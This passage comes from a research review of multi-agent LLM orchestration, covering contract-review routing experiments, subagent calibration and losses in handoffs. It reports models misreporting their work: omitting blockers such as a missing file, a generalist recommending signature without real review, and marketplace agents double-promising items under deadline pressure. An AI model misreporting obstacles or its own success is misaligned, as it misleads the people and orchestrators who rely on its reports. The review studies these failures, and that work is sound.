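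The approval agent also received the reviewer's identity in only 9 of the 240 runs (3.8%). This identity is part of a result's provenance, the record of who produced it, from what evidence and with what access. In 123 runs, the summary kept a warning but omitted the reviewer's identity and qualifications. The approval agent then could not distinguish a concern based on the company's policies from a generalist's suspicion, or tell that a generalist's silence about the data clause was much less informative than the legal reviewer's. The loss was largely a product of the design, because the summary form had no field for the reviewer's identity. The 3.8% figure therefore does not indicate how often this information would reach the approval agent in systems that do record it.

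### Why the orchestrator chose the generalist

Exaggerated bids from the generalist do not appear to explain the misrouting. Ma and colleagues converted self-ratings of low, medium and high into 0.33, 0.66 and 1, then subtracted the average score the same model had earned in the same role when working alone. The mean gap was −0.001 for the generalist and +0.148 for the commercial reviewer, which overrated itself the most but received only 5% of the contracts.

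Despite the generalist's near-zero average, its bids may have been a poor guide to this task, because bids that were too high could have offset others that were too low. The solo scores also average over all three defects. A generalist that fully detected the two easier defects and missed the third would score 0.67, so a rating of "medium" would be almost perfectly calibrated even though the generalist couldn't do the most important part of the review.

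The eight conditions give better evidence about the cause, because each changed one part of the set-up.

| Condition | Misrouted contracts | Rate and 95% interval | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23 of 30 | 77% (59% to 88%) | |
| No time pressure on the orchestrator | 6 of 30 | 20% (10% to 37%) | −56.7 points |
| Attested capability registry | 16 of 30 | 53% (36% to 70%) | −23.3 points |
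| Competitive bidding | 18 of 30 | 60% (42% to 75%) | −16.7 points |
| No incentive for the generalist to stay busy | 19 of 30 | 63% (46% to 78%) | −13.3 points |
| Generic brief, detailed brief and informed approval, combined | 67 of 90 | 74% (65% to 82%) | −2.2 points |

The intervals in the table are simple calculations from the counts and treat all runs as independent, although each model ran three times per condition. The last row combines three conditions, and its total is 149 minus the totals of the other rows. Two of these conditions changed how specific the brief was, and the third concerned the approval step, which comes after routing.

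Removing time pressure had by far the largest effect. This condition relaxed only the deadline in the orchestrator's brief. The reviewers' briefs still contained the 12-hour limit, so the reviewers had no reason to bid differently. Misrouting still fell by 56.7 points (95% interval 40.0 to 73.3, allowing for the repeated use of each model), because the orchestrator chose differently from the same kind of bids.

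Detection also improved, with the average score on the decisive clause rising from 38.3% to 71.7%. The same ten models ran in both conditions, so a different mix of models can't explain the rise. Moving 17 of 30 contracts from a reviewer that scores 35% to one that scores 84% would raise the average by about 28 points, so the change in routing probably accounts for most of the gain.

The orchestrator's baseline choices were understandable given its instructions. Let *V* and *L* again be the value of a correct result and the harm from a wrong one, and let *D* be the cost of missing the deadline. If the reviewers charge the same, it is worth waiting for the legal reviewer only when

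(*p*_legal − *p*_generalist)(*V* + *L*) > *D*

If the success rates are roughly 0.84 and 0.35, the generalist becomes the better choice once *D* exceeds 49% of *V* + *L*. A real company would probably accept a late review to avoid an unlimited transfer of its data abroad. But the orchestrator's instructions emphasised the deadline rather than the harm from a missed defect.

Whether the legal reviewer was available is also debatable, since it estimated several days for a job due in 12 hours. A person in the orchestrator's position might have asked for more time, but the orchestrator had to select one of the three, like a router without a "none of these" option.

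Changes aimed at the bidding had smaller effects. Removing the generalist's incentive to stay busy lowered misrouting by 13.3 points, which chance could easily produce in samples of 30. In the competitive bidding condition, the reviewers could revise their bids once. The generalist's wording became more assertive in 12 of 30 runs and less assertive in 7. Misrouting fell by 16.7 points (95% interval from a fall of 40.0 to a rise of 3.3), but it should have risen if assertive wording was the main cause. Teaching the generalist to bid more modestly would probably have helped much less than changing the orchestrator's deadline.

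The attested registry gave the orchestrator a source of information about the reviewers' capabilities other than the reviewers themselves. Misrouting fell from 23 contracts to 16, a borderline difference that could be due to chance, and more than half of the contracts still went to the wrong reviewer. The registry was free text, so the orchestrator could read it and still prioritize the deadline.

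Verified information has a much larger effect when the router must act on it. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten subagents, three of which greatly overstated their quality. A router that always took the highest claim chose one of those three every time and averaged a quality of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random choice averaged 0.68, and a router that used the true scores averaged 0.95. The router with the true scores had no deadline to consider and could only take the highest score.

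Following inflated claims was worse than random choice in only 10 of the 36 configurations Prakash tested, which varied how many subagents exaggerated and by how much. In a small test with Claude models on ten tasks, following the claims also did worse than random choice, averaging 8.90 out of 10 against 9.30. Choosing by verified quality did no better than random choice, with the same 9.30 average.

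Agents also favoured speed in a separate study, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a market where customers' agents buy from businesses' agents. Every model tested was strongly biased towards the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The parallel with the contract test is loose, because speed in the market meant replying first rather than promising to finish early.

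Deadlines can also distort what agents promise. *BazaarBench* (2026) tested five models in consumer marketplaces run by AI agents. When prompts included transaction targets and deadlines, all five tried more often to promise one item to several buyers. Total attempts rose from 71 to 107, although the prompts did not ask the agents to break any rules. The contract test could not reveal a similar effect on bids because the reviewers' own deadline was the same in every condition. Time pressure may therefore also have contributed to misrouting by distorting the bids.

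### A repair tested only on defective contracts

Ma and colleagues also tried to repair the workflow, starting from a failure an auditing agent had traced. In that run, the legal reviewer's estimate exceeded 12 hours and the orchestrator gave the contract to the generalist, which recommended signing without doing any substantive review. The next step summarised the contract as reviewed, with no open risks, and the approval agent could not see where that conclusion came from.

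The repair added a check that let the approval agent sign only if it had evidence of a legal review. That evidence had to belong to the current contract, come from the current review request and cover every important topic. A record of a call to the review tool was not enough.

In 20 new runs, the approval agent escalated every contract instead of signing it. But every contract in the retest was defective, so a check that escalated all contracts, including sound ones, would have done just as well. The study also retested another repair, meant to stop agents from disclosing restricted information. That retest did include a basic test of usefulness, and the employee still received an answer on the topic in all 20 runs.

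Twenty runs are few, even as evidence that the check stops bad contracts. Zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16.1%. Only 2.5% of runs in the original test failed at every stage. At that rate, 20 runs would contain no such failure about 60% of the time, even without any repair. The retest also used a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the ten in the original contract test.

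The retest measured whether contracts were signed but not which reviewer received them, so the orchestrator could have kept sending them to the generalist while the new check blocked the signatures. The company would then avoid signing a bad contract but would still lack a competent review of it. To find out whether the repaired workflow is useful, Ma and colleagues would need to include sound contracts and count how many receive both a proper legal review and a signature.

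## Why subagents report success on work they cannot do

The repair to the contract workflow did not require any reviewer to recognise that a contract was beyond its competence. Many subagents report success on work they cannot do. Some overestimate their chance of being right, while others run into an obstacle and leave it out of the report. Most of the research concerns overestimation, because researchers can easily measure it by asking a model for its probability of success and comparing the answer with the result.

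### Measuring confidence

Suppose two subagents each receive ten questions about pay and leave. Before starting each question, they state their chance of answering it correctly. Both get five right. Subagent A states 90% for five questions and gets four of them right, then states 70% for the other five and gets one right. Subagent B states 80% for all ten.

Both subagents predict an average success rate of 80% and achieve 50%, so both are overconfident by 30 percentage points. Both are also badly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities don't match the observed frequencies. Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group similar predictions, take the gap between stated confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps. The error is 0.30 for both subagents.

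The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and a subagent that always states 50% scores 0.25. The score depends on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well the stated probability separates successes from failures.

AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Subagent A has 25 such pairs. The success had higher confidence in 16, the two tied in 8, and the failure had higher confidence in 1, so its AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. All of subagent B's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.50, the same as chance.

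A company with a record of past results can correct both subagents by replacing each probability a subagent states with the rate at which that subagent succeeded when it stated that probability.

| Subagent | Stated probabilities | Overconfidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as stated | 90% and 70% | 30 points | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| A, corrected | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| B, as stated | 80% | 30 points | 0.34 | 0.50 |
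| B, corrected | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The correction removes the overconfidence but leaves AUROC unchanged, because it does not change the order of the predictions. Its practical value therefore differs between the two subagents. At the earlier prices (€10 for a right answer, €20 of harm from a wrong one and a cost of €0.50 per question), a subagent is worth using only if its chance of success is above 68%. Both of A's original figures are above 68%, so the orchestrator would give A all ten questions and lose €55. With the corrected figures, it would give A only the five questions rated at 80% and gain €17.50.

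The corrected figure for B is 50% on every question, so the orchestrator would assign B none of them. This avoids a loss and allows a fair comparison between B and other subagents on average, but no correction can show which five questions B would have answered correctly.

### Predictions before and during coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. In one set of runs, the models wrote the code. In another, they saw the same tasks and stated only how likely they were to solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned them that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake.

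Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most still had an AUROC above chance, meaning they tended to give higher probabilities to tasks they could solve than to tasks they could not. They were closer to A than to B in the example, though they distinguished the two kinds of task less well than A did.

In the next experiment, a model played a software contractor and received nine job offers in a row. It earned $1 for correct code, lost $1 for incorrect code and got nothing for declining, so accepting was profitable on average only when its chance of success was above 50%. Barkan and colleagues drew the jobs in equal proportion from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A contractor that accepted every job would break even, and one that accepted only the jobs it could do would average $0.50 per offer. The model could see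 the results of its earlier jobs and was prompted to learn from its failures.

All the models remained overconfident, with average predictions above 50% even at the ninth offer, but some became more cautious. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the jobs, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 accepted jobs at almost the same rate throughout and earned roughly nothing. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved their profits the most, mainly by declining more jobs, because they became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

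Each model's decisions mostly matched its predictions: it accepted jobs above a fairly stable threshold of stated confidence and declined those below it. The poor decisions came from inflated estimates, so telling a subagent to decline when it is unsure may achieve little if it is rarely unsure. Learning from earlier failures may not help much either, because a subagent that starts each task with a new context window has no memory of them.

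Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning in these two experiments because a model that could reason at length might have solved the task before predicting. They allowed it for some models in a third experiment, which used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, where an agent fixes a reported bug in a real code repository. Each of the ten models could make up to 70 tool calls per task and gave a new estimate after each call. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the accuracy of their estimates counted, not whether they fixed the bug.

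Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with a task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. It rose more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, but it kept rising, so their discrimination between the two improved early on and then fell below its starting level. Most of the OpenAI models improved in discrimination as they worked. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than the others.

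### A second agent on the same model

An orchestrator could ask another agent to judge whether a subagent will succeed or has succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a difficult benchmark where the average task requires changing about 107 lines of code across four files. The judges always ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, and they could read files but not run the code.

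One judge saw the task and the repository before any work began. Another reviewed the finished code, and a third did the same with instructions to look for bugs.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
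| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini had the largest gap after the work, predicting a 77% success rate when the actual rate was 22%. Its predictions before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another. The models also erred toward overconfidence. Across all three models and all methods, 62% of the predictions for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the predictions for successful tasks were below 30%.

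Seeing the finished code did not help the judges separate good work from bad. All three models were slightly worse at this after the work than before it. None of these differences is statistically significant (GPT's AUROC before the work, for example, has a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.75), so it is safer to conclude that ordinary review did not visibly help than that it did harm.

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates when the coding agent was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Over that period, average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which ended up underestimating itself. Such a fall is a weak reason for an orchestrator to stop the work, because confidence fell by similar amounts whether the work eventually succeeded or failed. Claude's fell slightly more on the successes (46 points) than on the failures (38 points).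 Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

Barkan and colleagues had found the opposite trend in Claude models, which grew more confident as they worked. The two studies used different tasks and models, but their results may also differ because of which agent they questioned. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to look for signs of confusion in a record of unfinished work.

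Looking for bugs reduced reviewers' overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. In one case, a coding agent had to make a book catalogue return a new identifier, and its one-line addition failed. The ordinary reviewer found the addition plausible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

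Whether the instruction improves judgement seems to depend on the model. For GPT, it lowered confidence almost equally on working code (11 points) and faulty code (12 points). A statistical correction of the ordinary reviews, fitted to known outcomes, gave much better calibration, with an expected error of 0.01 against 0.30. But such a correction keeps the order of the predictions, so the AUROC would still be only 0.58. The corrected figures would accurately estimate how often GPT succeeds, but they would do little to identify which pieces of code work.

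For the other two models, the instruction lowered confidence more on faulty code than on working code, by 18 points versus 5 for Gemini and 16 versus 8 for Claude. This is the desired pattern, but with 100 tasks neither difference is statistically significant. Searching for bugs also cost more, at $0.52 per task compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

Agreement between models was a poor sign of accuracy. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. That is lower than any of the models' success rates, so a shared prediction probably counted as correct only if it was right for all three models' attempts. Even so, an orchestrator that treated three matching predictions as confirmation would have been badly misled. When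 the judges looked for bugs, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

### Possible causes

These experiments show that models overestimate themselves, but were not designed to find out why. Kaddour and colleagues checked whether models favour their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own code 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of code, so favouritism cannot be the main cause.

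A common explanation is that training and grading reward guesses. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Training on such scores should favour guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). With a one-point penalty, the threshold is 50%, as in the contract game.

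This argument explains why a model might answer despite a low chance of success. It does not directly explain why the model would state a high chance when asked, especially in tests whose prompts stress the consequences of mistakes or the importance of accurate estimates. Ordinary training may never reward accurate estimates, and so may not teach models to make them.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, provides some evidence for that possibility. The experiment trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household chores that it carried out through text commands. At every step, the model gave both its next action and its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. One version of the training rewarded only success and correct formatting. Other versions added a reward for accurate confidence, based on

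1 − (*c* − *y*)²

which is one minus the Brier score for a single prediction. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)². This is highest when *c* equals *p*, so the model gains nothing by overstating or understating its chances.

Training without the confidence reward barely changed the expected calibration error, which was 0.42 before training and 0.43 after. Adding the reward lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the model still completed about 20% of its tasks. Training for success alone therefore didn't correct the model's poor confidence estimates, but this doesn't show that such training caused them. The comparison is also weak because training for success didn't raise the success rate.

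Much of the improvement in calibration came from the model learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and a model that always reported its true average success rate would have almost no calibration error. Discrimination also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 over the first three steps of an attempt.

The model became better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail. The first ability is more useful to an orchestrator deciding where to send a task. The model already had some of this ability at the first step, before the simulated house had responded. In a second text environment, based on adventure games, the model also became better at telling good attempts from bad ones early on.

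A separate experiment by Hathidara used recordings of the same model shopping on a simulated website. AUROC was 0.50 before training and 0.56 after training that rewarded only copying the recorded actions in the right format. Adding a reward for confidence raised it to between 0.82 and 0.88, and six formulas for that reward gave similar results. Part of that gain may come from easy cues, because a predictor using only the step number and output length reached 0.80.

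Self-assessment therefore seems trainable, at least in simple settings, and the work of Xie and colleagues with Shopify's subagents also suggests that it can be trained. As with trained routers, undetected errors in a company's records would spoil the training.

The idea that an expert role raises confidence is still conjecture. A prompt such as "You are a senior finance specialist" implies that the subagent will receive finance questions and can answer them, so declining one would be out of character. Hu and colleagues measured how expert roles change accuracy, not stated confidence. The evidence that prompts can lower confidence is better. The instruction to look for bugs lowered it, and the legal reviewer's prompt led it to hedge in the contract test. A direct test would give the same model the same questions with and without the role and compare the probabilities it states.

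Missing information works differently, because a model's estimate can depend only on the information it has. Suppose the finance subagent is used at five companies and cannot open the staff handbook at any of them. It answers "12 weeks" every time, which is right at one company and wrong at the other four. If the question and the rest of the context are identical, the subagent has no basis for more confidence at one company than at another, so its AUROC on these answers would be 0.5 however capable the model was.

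This follows from logic alone, but it explains only why the subagent can't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. A well-calibrated subagent in that position would state 20% confidence. If it states 80%, something other than the missing handbook, such as its training, must account for the difference.

Sometimes a model can identify missing information before a task and still overlook it later. In one task, Kaddour and colleagues asked for a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the judge estimated a 45% chance of success because the exact name of the setting would be hard to get right without an external reference. The judge that saw the finished code found its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the code failed. The researchers picked this single example as an illustration, but it does show how a finished result can hide a gap that was obvious beforehand. This is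 a particular danger for an orchestrator that receives only the result.

### Obstacles that a report leaves out

The finance subagent in the invented example did not report that its request for the handbook had been denied. Better estimates of its own ability might not have changed that, since it already had that information.

Recent models still omit such facts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, compares two new models with GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026) calls these "known obstacles" in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety documentation.

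OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists "Broken Search Tool" among its tests of deception towards users. Both cards use "deception" to describe a misleading report, whatever its cause.

OpenAI also reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. An instruction cannot supply a missing file, so the models must often have been able to report the obstacle but did not. An orchestrator may therefore get more useful information by asking a subagent to list every failed tool call and every file it could not open than by asking how confident it is. This would not help with a document that the subagent never tried to open.

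### Whether more capable models know their limits better

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models estimate their own limits more accurately. On the short Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to discriminate better, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trends. But most of the Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models. In the contract game, more capable models generally learned more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested showed no clear pattern.

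*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The small models have about nine billion parameters each, and Tmax is a version of Qwen with further training on such tasks. Before starting, all three models estimated their chance of success from the task description alone. The predicted rates below are each model's success rate on a single attempt plus its overconfidence.

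| Benchmark | Model | Actual success | Predicted success | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite (100 tasks) | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| TBLite (100 tasks) | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| TBLite (100 tasks) | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
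| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

The small models were clearly more overconfident than GLM-5.2, which also had the best Brier score on TBLite, at 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. GLM-5.2 predicted the highest success rate on both benchmarks, but its predictions were closer to its actual rate because it solved more tasks. With only three models, the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from differences in training.

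An orchestrator can't always choose between subagents by comparing their predicted chances of success. On one task, Qwen and GLM-5.2 had both predicted an 88% chance, but Qwen failed all 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32. On another task the predictions were informative. Qwen predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

Overconfidence on benchmarks like these will shrink as models improve, even if they keep predicting high success rates. Suvarna and colleagues put the best systems' success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at 87.4%. A model with that success rate cannot be overconfident by more than 12.6 percentage points, because it cannot predict more than 100%. The newest models that Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues tested date from around the end of 2025, so the exact figures in both studies probably overstate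 the problem for current models on the same tasks.

A competence mismatch does not shrink in the same way. In almost all of these experiments, the agent had the code repository, the tools and permission to use them, and it failed because the problem was difficult. A subagent that can't open the handbook may fail on an easy question however good its model is. If it succeeds on 30% of leave questions, it can still be overconfident by up to 70 percentage points.

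The contract test is the closest to an exception, since the generalist had to rate its ability to do a review that required policies it could not open. Its self-ratings were close to accurate on average, but they covered the whole review, so they could not show whether the generalist recognised that it was likely to get the data clause wrong.

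## What the orchestrator can tell from a subagent's report

A subagent that hits an obstacle or has good reason to doubt its answer can warn the orchestrator only through its report. In a few cases, the software adds its own warning. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, Claude Code marks a subagent's output as partial if the subagent reaches its turn limit. Claude Code has no comparable way to mark an answer as a guess.

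### What a final answer leaves out

The finance subagent reported "12 weeks" without mentioning that a search had failed, that its request for the handbook was denied, or that the number was a guess. If the subagent also considered 14 and 16 weeks before settling on 12, the orchestrator can't see that either.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe this loss mathematically. Before it reports, a subagent gives some probability to each possible answer. Call this distribution π. The report reduces it to a single answer, Φ(π), such as the most probable one. Suppose one subagent gives 12 weeks a probability of 95%, while another gives 36% to 12 weeks, 34% to 16 and 30% to 14. Both report "12 weeks". Whatever formula *g* the orchestrator uses to decide how far to trust a report,

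*g*(Φ(π₁)) = *g*(Φ(π₂))

because the two reports are identical. The orchestrator can still notice that an answer looks odd, but it can't recover the difference between the two subagents.

Real reports can include more than an answer, so Shi and colleagues tested how much different additions help to identify uncertain questions. A very small model, Qwen-1.5B, searched the web and answered questions that require combining several facts. The researchers sampled several answers to each question and labelled the question uncertain if the answers varied widely in meaning. They measured how well a second component could pick out the uncertain questions. With the answer alone, its AUROC was 0.62. Adding a numerical uncertainty score raised this to 0.67, and adding a written description of the doubts raised it to 0.79. Passing on part of the model's internal state gave the best result, 0.87, but a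 company cannot do this if it can reach the model only through its provider's interface.

Doubts expressed in words were much more useful than a number. But the test measured whether the component could detect unstable answers, so a subagent that answers "12 weeks" every time would count as certain even if that answer is wrong.

### Evidence and full records

An orchestrator could ask for more than the answer, at a price.

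| What comes back | In the parental leave example | What the orchestrator can judge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | "Full-time employees receive 12 weeks of paid parental leave." | Whether the format is right and the number believable | One sentence |
| Answer with evidence | "12 weeks, unconfirmed. Payroll ledger: no match. Staff handbook: access denied." | Whether the evidence supports the answer | A few lines, chosen by the subagent |
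| Full record | Every message, tool call and tool output | Anything that left a trace | Often tens of thousands of characters |

Two recent systems use the middle option. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a subagent can finish, ask for a different task or more resources, or recommend giving up. It must support its message with exact quotations from tool output, without adding conclusions. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) attaches references to the evidence and marks each part of a job as resolved or unresolved depending on whether the evidence is sufficient, so a job can be unresolved even after every agent working on it has stopped.

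Such a format would help with the leave question because the finance subagent has nothing to quote in support of 12 weeks, and the orchestrator would see that the quote was missing. It would help less if the subagent quoted a passage that looked relevant but left out another that contradicted it.

A full record avoids that selection, but it is long. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the difference in a related setting, where one coding agent takes over another's unfinished work. They interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A second agent then received the code as it stood, either alone or with one of three accounts of the earlier work.

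| What the successor received | Median length of first prompt | Solved by Qwen | Solved by Gemma | Solved by Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 7,200 characters | 46% | 43% | 34% |
| Code and full log | 87,000 characters | 53% | 49% | 49% |
| Code and free-form notes | 9,800 characters | 51% | 44% | 44% |
| Code and notes with fixed fields | 10,000 characters | 51% | 44% | 45% |

The full log gave the highest success rate for all three models. The gains from notes were statistically significant only for Devstral. All three accounts, even the long full log, also reduced the total text that successors processed, by 42% to 63%, because the successors spent less effort rediscovering what the first agent had done.

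The log might not help an orchestrator, which usually wants to use a result rather than continue the work. It added about 80,000 characters to the prompt, compared with less than 3,000 for notes. Logs of that length from ten subagents would give an orchestrator 800,000 characters to read, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). OpenAI's *Subagents*, a documentation page for Codex, recommends returning summaries for this reason and warns that a model's performance declines as its context fills with less relevant details.

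A system can also keep the full record outside the orchestrator's context and reopen it when necessary. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) describes an orchestrator that can start new work from a subagent's full context. On tasks that required code with a machine-checked proof of correctness, the orchestrator solved a wider range of medium-difficulty problems than a single agent and used fewer tokens, although the single agent did better on the hardest problems. Claude Code can also resume a subagent that has stopped. But a confident wrong result gives the orchestrator no reason to go back to the finished task.

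Summaries lose more when an agent writes them from other summaries. This can happen when subagents have their own subagents, and Anthropic notes that a parent agent may also summarise a subagent's report again when it responds. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied repeated summaries in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. It compared one agent that played eight rounds and kept its whole history with eight agents that played one round each, each leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. Across six models, the notes failed to pass on between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history.

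Agents that received the full history did as well as the single agent, so changing agents was harmless in itself. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writers could consult the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. Telling the writers to record evidence, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, changed little. One likely reason is that some rules only become apparent over several rounds, and a writer who has seen one round doesn't know which details matter. A subagent that reports once to its orchestrator should lose less than these chains did, but it can also leave out a detail whose importance it doesn't recognise.

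### The same model on both sides

*Lost in Delegation* (November 2026) measured how delegation affects accuracy on simple factual questions. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, all released in 2025. The questions covered books' publication years, Nobel laureates' ages when they received the prize, countries' economic growth rates and products' launch years. Each prompt covered several independent facts, such as the publication years of five books, so the work was easy to divide.

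Each set of questions had one version about facts from before the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates their training data end) and one about later facts. The researchers compared a model without tools, a single agent with web search, and two kinds of delegation. Under forced delegation, the orchestrator had to send every fact to a subagent with web search. Under optional delegation, it could answer from memory when it was confident of the answer. The orchestrator could not search the web itself, and it saw only the subagents' final answers.

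| Set-up | Accuracy before the cutoff | Accuracy after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The orchestrator setup differed from the single agent in its handoff, where the orchestrator had to write a brief and the subagent had to return a report. A gap in model strength cannot explain the drop, because the orchestrator and its subagents always ran on the same model. A smaller search budget cannot explain it either, because the single agent could make two searches per fact, while an orchestrator could call two subagents per fact, each of which could make two searches.

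The averages combine very different results. Forced delegation was worse than a single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, question set and period, better in 10 and tied in one. Under forced delegation, GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates fell from 0.89 to 0.35. GPT-5 accounts for more than half of the average loss after the cutoff, even without counting its results on products. Claude's accuracy on the same growth rates rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, and Qwen's accuracy on recent products rose by 25 percentage points. The study therefore shows that a handoff can greatly reduce accuracy even between equally strong models, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the model.

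### Wrong briefs and unreported failures

Some errors began before the subagent started work. The book prompts listed titles without saying they were books, and orchestrators often added a guess about what kind of work a title was. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate, its guesses were right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for books published after its cutoff. As a single agent, GPT-5 also guessed in its search queries, but 63% of its guesses about recent books were right.

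In one case, the user wanted the year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, the orchestrator, instead assigned a subagent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song "The Night We Met", and the subagent correctly answered 2015. Evidence about the song would not have exposed the mistake, because the orchestrator had already interpreted the request as being about the song.

*The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel, but GPT-5, the orchestrator, asked its subagent about "the most notable film or short film" of that title. The subagent came across the novel three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and GPT-5 passed that year on to the user. If the subagent had listed the novel in its report as a result it rejected, GPT-5 would have had a chance to correct its brief.

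Other errors followed failed page visits. Websites refused access on 13% of the single agents' page visits, 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. Single agents correctly answered 73% of the questions where a site refused access, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. These gaps are much larger than the overall differences in accuracy, though refusals may have been more common on questions where delegation did badly for other reasons.

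The orchestrator can't see that a site has blocked a subagent, so it can't respond by looking elsewhere, as a single agent could. Each new subagent also starts without memory of the last one's attempts. With the unreported World Bank page, the orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same block.

The researchers tried to fix this by telling subagents to report every page they could not open. On recent growth rates, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation and from 0.43 to 0.51 under optional delegation, still far below the single agent's 0.89. For gpt-oss, accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.64 under forced delegation and from 0.70 to 0.62 under optional delegation. Each figure comes from only 30 prompts, so chance could explain changes of this size. A separate instruction not to repeat equivalent searches had almost no effect.

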